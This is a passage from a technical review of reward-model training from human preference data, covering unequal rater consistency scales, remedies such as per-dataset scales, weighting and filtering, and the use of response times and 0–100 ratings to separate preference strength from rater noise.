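With a μ of 1 for both subjects, the model would give the better answer 88.1% of the time in each. Instead, it moves more than five times as far in the subject with careful raters. If prompts on the two subjects are equally common, the subject with careful raters accounts for 84% of the total movement. Raising τ to reduce the movement would weaken the training in both subjects. No single penalty produces 88.1% in both, because the subject with careful raters needs a τ of 1 and the other needs 0.25.

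Distorted trade-offs can also make training favour the wrong answer. If careless harmlessness raters cause the combined reward to favour A by 0.5 instead of B, a model trained with the same penalty gives A 73.1% of the time. With the correct gaps, it would give B that often.

A low μ isn't the same as uncertainty about the reward. After a million comparisons, the developer would know the careless raters' choice rate very precisely, and the learned gap would still be 0.5. This weakens one possible defence of the larger movement, that a model should change more where raters are more consistent because the evidence there is better. The defence is stronger if the low log-odds come from real disagreement among users, because the developer may then want a smaller change.

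### A scale for each dataset

The direct remedy is to fit one reward function to all the datasets but give each its own scale. As with separate scales for raters, this works only if the datasets share some pairs, and the careful and careless pools in the first example share none.

Suppose the careless pool also compares A with B. Its log-odds will be 0.5, against 2 for the careful pool, so the careful pool's scale is four times as high. Multiplying the careless pool's log-odds of 1 for B over C by four gives a gap of 4, which is again twice A's lead over B. If each pool compared A with B 1,000 times, the standard error of the estimated ratio of scales would be about 14% of its value. With 100 comparisons each, it would be about 44%.

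The correction assumes that the gap between A and B is the same for both pools. If the pools share several pairs, the developer can check this assumption with the Swait–Louviere test.

Because a reward model can score any text, two datasets don't need answers in common if both contain, say, accurate and inaccurate ones and the reward gives accuracy the same weight everywhere. But a flexible model can instead learn that accuracy matters less in the subjects that the careless pool labelled, which would explain the choices equally well without a separate scale for that pool.

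Overlap is harder to arrange for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness raters could also judge some shared pairs for helpfulness, which would show how consistent they are compared with the helpfulness raters. But the developer would then have to assume that the harmlessness raters judge harmlessness as consistently as they judge helpfulness.

Xing proves that giving every pair its own scale would leave the sizes of the gaps undetermined, as it did for survey questions.

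### Weighting, filtering and separate models

Other remedies change how much each comparison counts. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) applies data weighting to reward models because preference data are noisy and come from many sources. When a model can't fit all the comparisons, weighting can change which ones it fits more closely, and could correct the ranking in Xing's example. But weighting doesn't change the fitted gaps when different pools judge different pairs and the model fits perfectly. The careless pool's choices imply a gap of 1 between B and C at full weight or a tenth of it.

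Filtering can create new distortions. Pan and colleagues set their method to drop a share of the data equal to the estimated noise rate. Suppose a filter treats minority answers as mistakes and removes half of them. A pair that split 70 to 30 becomes 70 to 15, raising its log-odds from 0.85 to 1.54, while a pair that split 90 to 10 becomes 90 to 5, raising its log-odds from 2.20 to 2.89. Both gaps grow by ln 2, which is a much larger proportional increase for the smaller one.

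Leaving out whole datasets may sometimes help. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that a reward model trained on nearly all the popular open preference datasets scored 68.9 on average, while one trained on a single mixture scored 69.4. The difference is small, and it could come from the choice of subjects or from conflicting preferences as easily as from unequal scales.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that receives different instructions for different kinds of preference and has a penalty that keeps its scores between −5 and 5. The penalty prevents extremely large gaps but does not ensure that one unit of reward means the same in coding as in poetry.

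*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single reward function with a mixture of four for learning from people's judgements of simulated robots. The method had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks, though it wasn't best on every task. It was designed for raters who apply different criteria, but the mixture depends on the robot's movements, not on who gave the label. It therefore can't use different scales for a careful and a careless rater who judge the same movements.

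### When pooling does no harm

Pooling preserves the ratios between reward gaps if every rater has the same μ and the same preferences. If that shared μ is low, though, the developer needs more comparisons. Xing shows that when log-odds are small, the number needed to tell which of two answers is better grows as 1/μ², so halving μ roughly quadruples it. In the small simulated world in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), slightly more noise did not change the results, but halving μ made them worse. If raters judge a pair correctly 90% of the time, halving μ lowers that to 75%.

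Unequal scales do less harm when the developer needs only a ranking. With enough data, the fitted order will be correct if raters share the same preferences, draw their pairs at random and compare every pair equally often, as in the simulations with randomly assigned AI judges.

Having different pools judge different prompts can also be harmless when developers use the reward model only to pick the best of several answers to the same prompt. If one pool judged all the comparisons for that prompt, its scale multiplies every gap between those answers equally, so the best answer still ranks first. The same rewards would cause problems in training with a KL penalty, where the size of the gap determines how far the model moves.

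## Response times and other evidence beyond the choices

Collecting more comparisons can't separate preference strength from consistency, because every comparison measures the same product of scale and gap. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence. Some record response times, since people tend to decide faster when the gap is large. Others ask people for ratings or ask how strong their preference is. These signals add information, but each has its own arbitrary unit.

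### Why more labels don't help

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine unknown quantities. Xing calculates it for a single comparison when the gap Δ and the scale μ are both unknown. If q = σ(μΔ) is the probability of choosing the better answer, the information forms this matrix:

| | Gap | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | μ² × q(1 − q) | μΔ × q(1 − q) |
| Scale | μΔ × q(1 − q) | Δ² × q(1 − q) |

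The second row is the first multiplied by Δ/μ, so the matrix has rank one and contains only one independent piece of information. Repeating the comparison n times multiplies every entry by n and leaves the rank at one. For a rater with a gap of 2 and a scale of 0.5, the product is 1, and its estimate would have a standard error of about 0.07 with 1,000 answers and 0.007 with 100,000, but neither sample would separate the gap from the scale.

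An even split between two answers can mean that they are close in value or that raters can't see the difference. In the standard model, a comparison is most informative when the split is near 50–50. But Xing points out that if the split is even because μ is close to zero, the label carries almost no information about the gap in value.

### The drift-diffusion model

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, use response times to learn about preferences. Their 2018 working paper cites evidence that people answer faster when options are further apart, from experiments on which of two numbers is larger and on people's favourite colours. The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use widely, explains this pattern and the choices together:

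1. The rater spends a fixed time taking in the two answers.
2. Evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the better answer at a speed equal to the gap, while random fluctuations push it up and down.
3. The rater picks A when the evidence reaches a barrier at +a, or B when it reaches a barrier at −a.
4. The decision time is the time the evidence takes to reach either barrier.

A large gap carries the evidence to the correct barrier quickly. A high barrier represents caution, because the rater waits for more evidence and makes fewer mistakes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the formulas, which we can write as

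P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2a × gap))

mean decision time = (a / gap) × (P(A) − P(B))

The first is the logit formula with μ = 2a. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) and *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also note that the model reduces to logit or Bradley–Terry when the analyst ignores response times.

Choices alone give 2a × gap. Dividing P(A) − P(B) by the mean decision time gives gap/a. Multiplying the two cancels the barrier a and leaves 2 × gap², so the analyst can solve for the gap. The table applies this to the three raters from the start, with time in arbitrary units.

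| Rater | Gap | Barrier a | Chooses A | Mean decision time | Log-odds | (P(A) − P(B)) ÷ time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 73.1% | 0.058 | 1 | 8 |
| Second | 1 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.231 | 1 | 2 |
| Third | 2 | 0.5 | 88.1% | 0.190 | 2 | 4 |

The first two raters have the same record of choices, but the first decides four times as fast. For the first rater, 2 × gap² = 1 × 8, so the gap is 2. For the second, 2 × gap² = 1 × 2, so the gap is 1.

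Response times are most useful when preferences are strong. With a barrier of 1, doubling the gap from 2 to 4 raises the probability of the better choice only from 98.2% to 99.97%, but it roughly halves the mean decision time. Li and colleagues describe an online shop whose users skip nearly every product, so their choices hardly distinguish mild from strong dislike. In simulations based on three real datasets, their system made fewer errors identifying a person's favourite option when it used response times. The system estimates only gap/a, which is enough to rank one person's options but not to compare preference strength between people.

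### The model's own arbitrary unit

The calculation for the three raters works because the formulas fix the size of the random fluctuations at 1. If the fluctuations have standard deviation s per unit of time, the log-odds become 2a × gap/s². Doubling the gap, the barrier and s together changes neither the choices nor the response times. A rater with a gap of 2, a barrier of 1 and fluctuations of size 2 would have the same record as the second rater in the table.

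The estimated gap is therefore gap/s. Response times can reveal when a rater chooses erratically because they stop weighing the evidence too early. But if the evidence itself is noisy, perhaps because the rater finds the subject confusing, the model can't distinguish that noise from a weaker preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that researchers have no agreed rule for converting a difference in utility into a drift rate, beyond requiring both to favour the same option.

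Comparisons within one person are safer than comparisons between people. If a rater's fluctuations stay the same size all day, we can use the model to tell whether their log-odds are lower in the evening because the barrier is lower or because the gaps are smaller. Comparing two people also requires assuming that their fluctuations are equally large.

### When the distribution of noise is unknown

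Logit and the diffusion model both assume a particular kind of noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that without an assumption like this, one can't even tell from choice frequencies which option has the higher average utility. Suppose a rater prefers A by 1 unit of utility on 60% of occasions and B by 2 units on the other 40%. The rater usually picks A, but the average utility difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, in favour of B.

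Response times can expose this problem if the rater answers faster when the momentary gap is larger. In the example, the rater would choose B more quickly than A. The researchers prove that A's average utility is at least as high as B's if, for every cut-off time, the rater picked A at least as often as B among the answers given within that time. The example fails this test because the fastest answers all favour B, so the analyst would draw no conclusion from the 60%.

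If the noise is symmetric, the analyst can also use response times to tell which of two gaps is larger. For each pair of answers, the analyst counts how often the rater chose the less popular answer, then finds the response time within which the rater chose the more popular answer that many times. If A wins 731 of 1,000 comparisons with B, then B wins 269, so the analyst uses the response time of the 269th-fastest choice of A. The pair with the shorter time has the larger gap.

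This comparison works even if the amount of noise differs between pairs. Suppose one pair has a gap of 2 and a scale of 0.5, and another has a gap of 1 and a scale of 1. The rater picks the better answer 73.1% of the time in both, but the cut-off is earlier for the first pair. This is because, by the proof, the cut-off equals the response time when the momentary gap is twice the pair's average gap, which makes it 4 for the first pair and 2 for the second.

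The method gives the order of the gaps but not their sizes. It needs many answers to each pair, and the relationship between gap and response time must be the same for both pairs. If the noise also has the same shape in every pair, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can predict exact choice probabilities for some pairs the rater has never compared.

### Recovering an average from anonymous raters

Repeating questions can distinguish disagreement between raters from inconsistency in a single rater's answers, but most preference datasets contain few repeats and many don't identify the rater. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses response times to recover the average preference when each anonymous rater answers only once.

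In the earlier group, half the members have log-odds of 3 for answer A and half have −1. The average is 1, but the pooled choices imply only 0.45. The method of Echenique and colleagues counts each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, then multiplies each value by a weight that depends on the response time. Very quick answers get large weights because they suggest strong preferences. With the right weights, the average of the weighted values equals the average gap, however the gaps vary between raters.

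The weights depend on the barrier, which the researchers estimate from the fastest responses. The frequency of these responses depends mainly on how far the evidence has to travel to reach the barrier. In simulations and in data on choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, the method performed about as well as a version that was given the barrier. Estimates from choices alone stayed biased regardless of the amount of data.

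However, the method assumes that all raters have the same barrier, which in the terms used here means the same μ. Echenique and colleagues compare this assumption to a common temperature in the Bradley–Terry model. They propose possible adjustments for raters with different barriers, but their main result corrects for disagreement between equally consistent raters and doesn't separate careful raters from careless ones.

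### How much information a response time contains

The experiment with tilted bars that Xing reanalysed is a direct test, because the experimenters knew how much closer one bar was to the target angle than the other in each trial. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

Xing measured information in bits, where one bit settles a question with two equally likely answers. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. A response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap.

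The 0.0001 figure follows largely from the design. Each bar was equally likely to be the closer one, so an analyst who doesn't know which bar was closer learns almost nothing about the size of the gap from whether someone picks the left bar. The analyst would learn more from repeated choices, but only about μ × gap. The 0.035 figure is also small, since distinguishing the four possible gap sizes could take up to two bits, so an analyst would need many response times to estimate a gap well.

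The experiment also recorded where people looked. At a given true gap, looking at one bar a second longer than the other went with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as one extra level of gap. But people may look longer at the bar they are about to choose, so this doesn't show that looking changes the choice. Xing also cautions that the task tested perception, whereas raters of AI answers report preferences.

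### ResponseRank

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, train reward models on signals of preference strength without assuming a formula for response times. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort the comparisons into groups within which the signal should have a consistent meaning, for example one group per annotator.
2. Rank the comparisons in each group from the fastest to the slowest.
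3. Add a dummy item with a gap of zero at the bottom.
4. Train the reward model to give the preferred answers a lead over the rejected ones, and to make those leads follow the ranking.

Suppose an annotator took 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another. The model learns to give the preferred answer a higher reward in both comparisons, with a larger gap in the first. The method compares each annotator only with themselves, so a slow reader's preferences don't all appear weak. For a group with a single comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss.

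Kaufmann and colleagues cite a theorem that, under suitable conditions, a complete ordering of a person's utility differences determines their utilities up to a zero point and unit. In principle, the ratios between those differences can therefore be recovered without knowing the person's scale. But the unit is arbitrary, so the theorem doesn't allow comparisons of preference strength between people.

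In simulations with known utilities, where each group had its own response speed, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed much of its advantage.

They then tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowd workers compared AI answers, with four annotations per comparison. The table shows the results on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models.

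| Signal of strength | Result compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 percentage points better |
| Annotator's statement that the preference was slight or clear | 0.6 points better, not significant (p = 0.41) |
| Response time | Performed poorly |

Annotators in MultiPref also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several categories and justify their answers, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this extra work obscured the time they spent choosing. Response times could still be useful on simpler tasks, but the experiment provides no evidence that they help when people compare AI answers.

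Agreement, the successful signal, is itself a count of choices. Four annotators are more likely to agree when the gap is large, but also when their scales (μ) are high. Using agreement gave the reward model better information about μ × gap, and the model matched the Bradley–Terry result with about 30% fewer pairs, but it couldn't separate μ from the gap.

The researchers also tested whether better rewards lead to better behaviour in four simulated control tasks, using differences in true reward as the signal. Performance generally improved, but they ran each setting only five times and the differences in performance were often within the margin of error.

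### What a slow answer means

Response times include more than the time spent deciding. Long answers take longer to read, and a rater may check a fact or answer the phone. Li and colleagues assume that this extra time is constant and known, though not knowing it made little difference in their experiments. The assumption is harder to defend for AI answers, which can range from one line to several pages. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe separating decision time from reading and deliberation as a challenge for future work.

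Fast answers are ambiguous too, because a rater who clicks through without reading also answers very quickly. With enough repeats of each pair, the diffusion model would distinguish these careless clicks from strong preferences, because the choices would split evenly. But if each pair has only one answer, ResponseRank would treat the careless clicks as the rater's strongest preferences. Grouping by annotator wouldn't help if the same person read some pairs but not others.

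Choice modellers have often interpreted time in the opposite way, treating a quick answer as a sign of low engagement. Karim and colleagues used the time people took to help sort them into scale classes, and Hess and Rose suggested a joint model in which a hidden variable affects both the choices and some measure of engagement. Such a model could take the form

μ = e^(c × engagement)

log response time = b + d × engagement + error

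with c and d both positive. More engaged people then answer more slowly and more consistently. The choices and the times together can estimate how engagement varies, provided that preference strength doesn't also affect the times.

That does not hold in the diffusion model. In the table of three raters, the first is faster than the second because of a lower barrier, which fits the engagement model, but the third is faster than the second because of a larger gap, which does not fit it. An analyst using an engagement model would mistake the third rater's strong preferences for haste, while one who read every fast answer as a strong preference would misjudge a hasty rater. A combined model would let the barrier vary with engagement and the drift vary with the gap, but it would still need a fixed value for the size of the random fluctuations.

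### Ratings from 0 to 100

Repeated ratings show both the gap in points between two answers and how much the scores vary, but these are hard to compare across raters because raters use the points differently. Suppose one rater gives answers A and B average scores of 80 and 40, with a standard deviation of 40 points for each answer. Another gives them 60 and 40, with a standard deviation of 20. If the errors are normal and independent, both would score A higher about 76% of the time. The first rater may have stronger preferences and larger errors, or may spread the same judgements over more of the scale.

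Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for such differences by fitting a line for each rater:

score = slope × reward + offset + error

The reward comes from a model trained on everyone's preferences. A rater with a high offset gives generous scores, while a rater with a steep slope gives widely separated ones. Someone with few ratings will have an unreliable line, so PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, moves each slope and offset towards the average. A rater's own estimate gets the weight

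variance between raters / (variance between raters + sampling variance of the estimate)

If the average slope is 10, a rater's own slope is 20 and the two variances are equal, the weight is one half and the corrected slope is 15.

Raj tested the method on the PRISM ratings. The table gives the typical error in predicting new scores from 1,394 raters.

| Method | Error in points | Change from one shared line |
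|---|---|---|
| One line for all raters | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| PEBS | 23.33 | −8.58% |

On the harm ratings in PluriHarms, the reduction was 9.66%. PEBS needed about five ratings per person to improve on the shared line, and did worse than the line with around three. It gave worse predictions for 28.1% of raters. Raj recommends checking the results for minority raters, because the method pulls its estimates for unusual people towards the average.

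The results depended on the reward model. On another dataset, HelpSteer2, the correction greatly increased the error for two of four models trained to predict coherence, although it worked for the same models when they were trained to predict verbosity. Raj's formula for the benefit predicted an 18% improvement on the slight-or-clear preferences in MultiPref, but the actual improvement was 0.5%.

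Most of the gain on PRISM has little to do with preference strength. Correcting the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%, and adding slopes contributed about another percentage point. An offset shifts all of a rater's scores equally, so it cancels out of the difference between two answers' scores. PEBS also left pairwise accuracy at 68.3%, as Raj expected, because a line with a positive slope never changes which answer has the higher score.

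Only the slope affects the size of a rater's gaps, and slopes can differ for several reasons. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in what raters value, because the slopes differ by much more than rating noise would explain. But a lasting habit of using the ends of the scale would also produce reliable differences, and so would disagreement with the shared reward model. A consistent rater with minority tastes can get a shallow slope, just as they get a low μ in models of pairwise choices. Researchers could ask all raters to score some answers by an agreed set of points, as in calibration with a known reward. The scores would show how each person uses the scale, provided they use it the same way for their own preferences.
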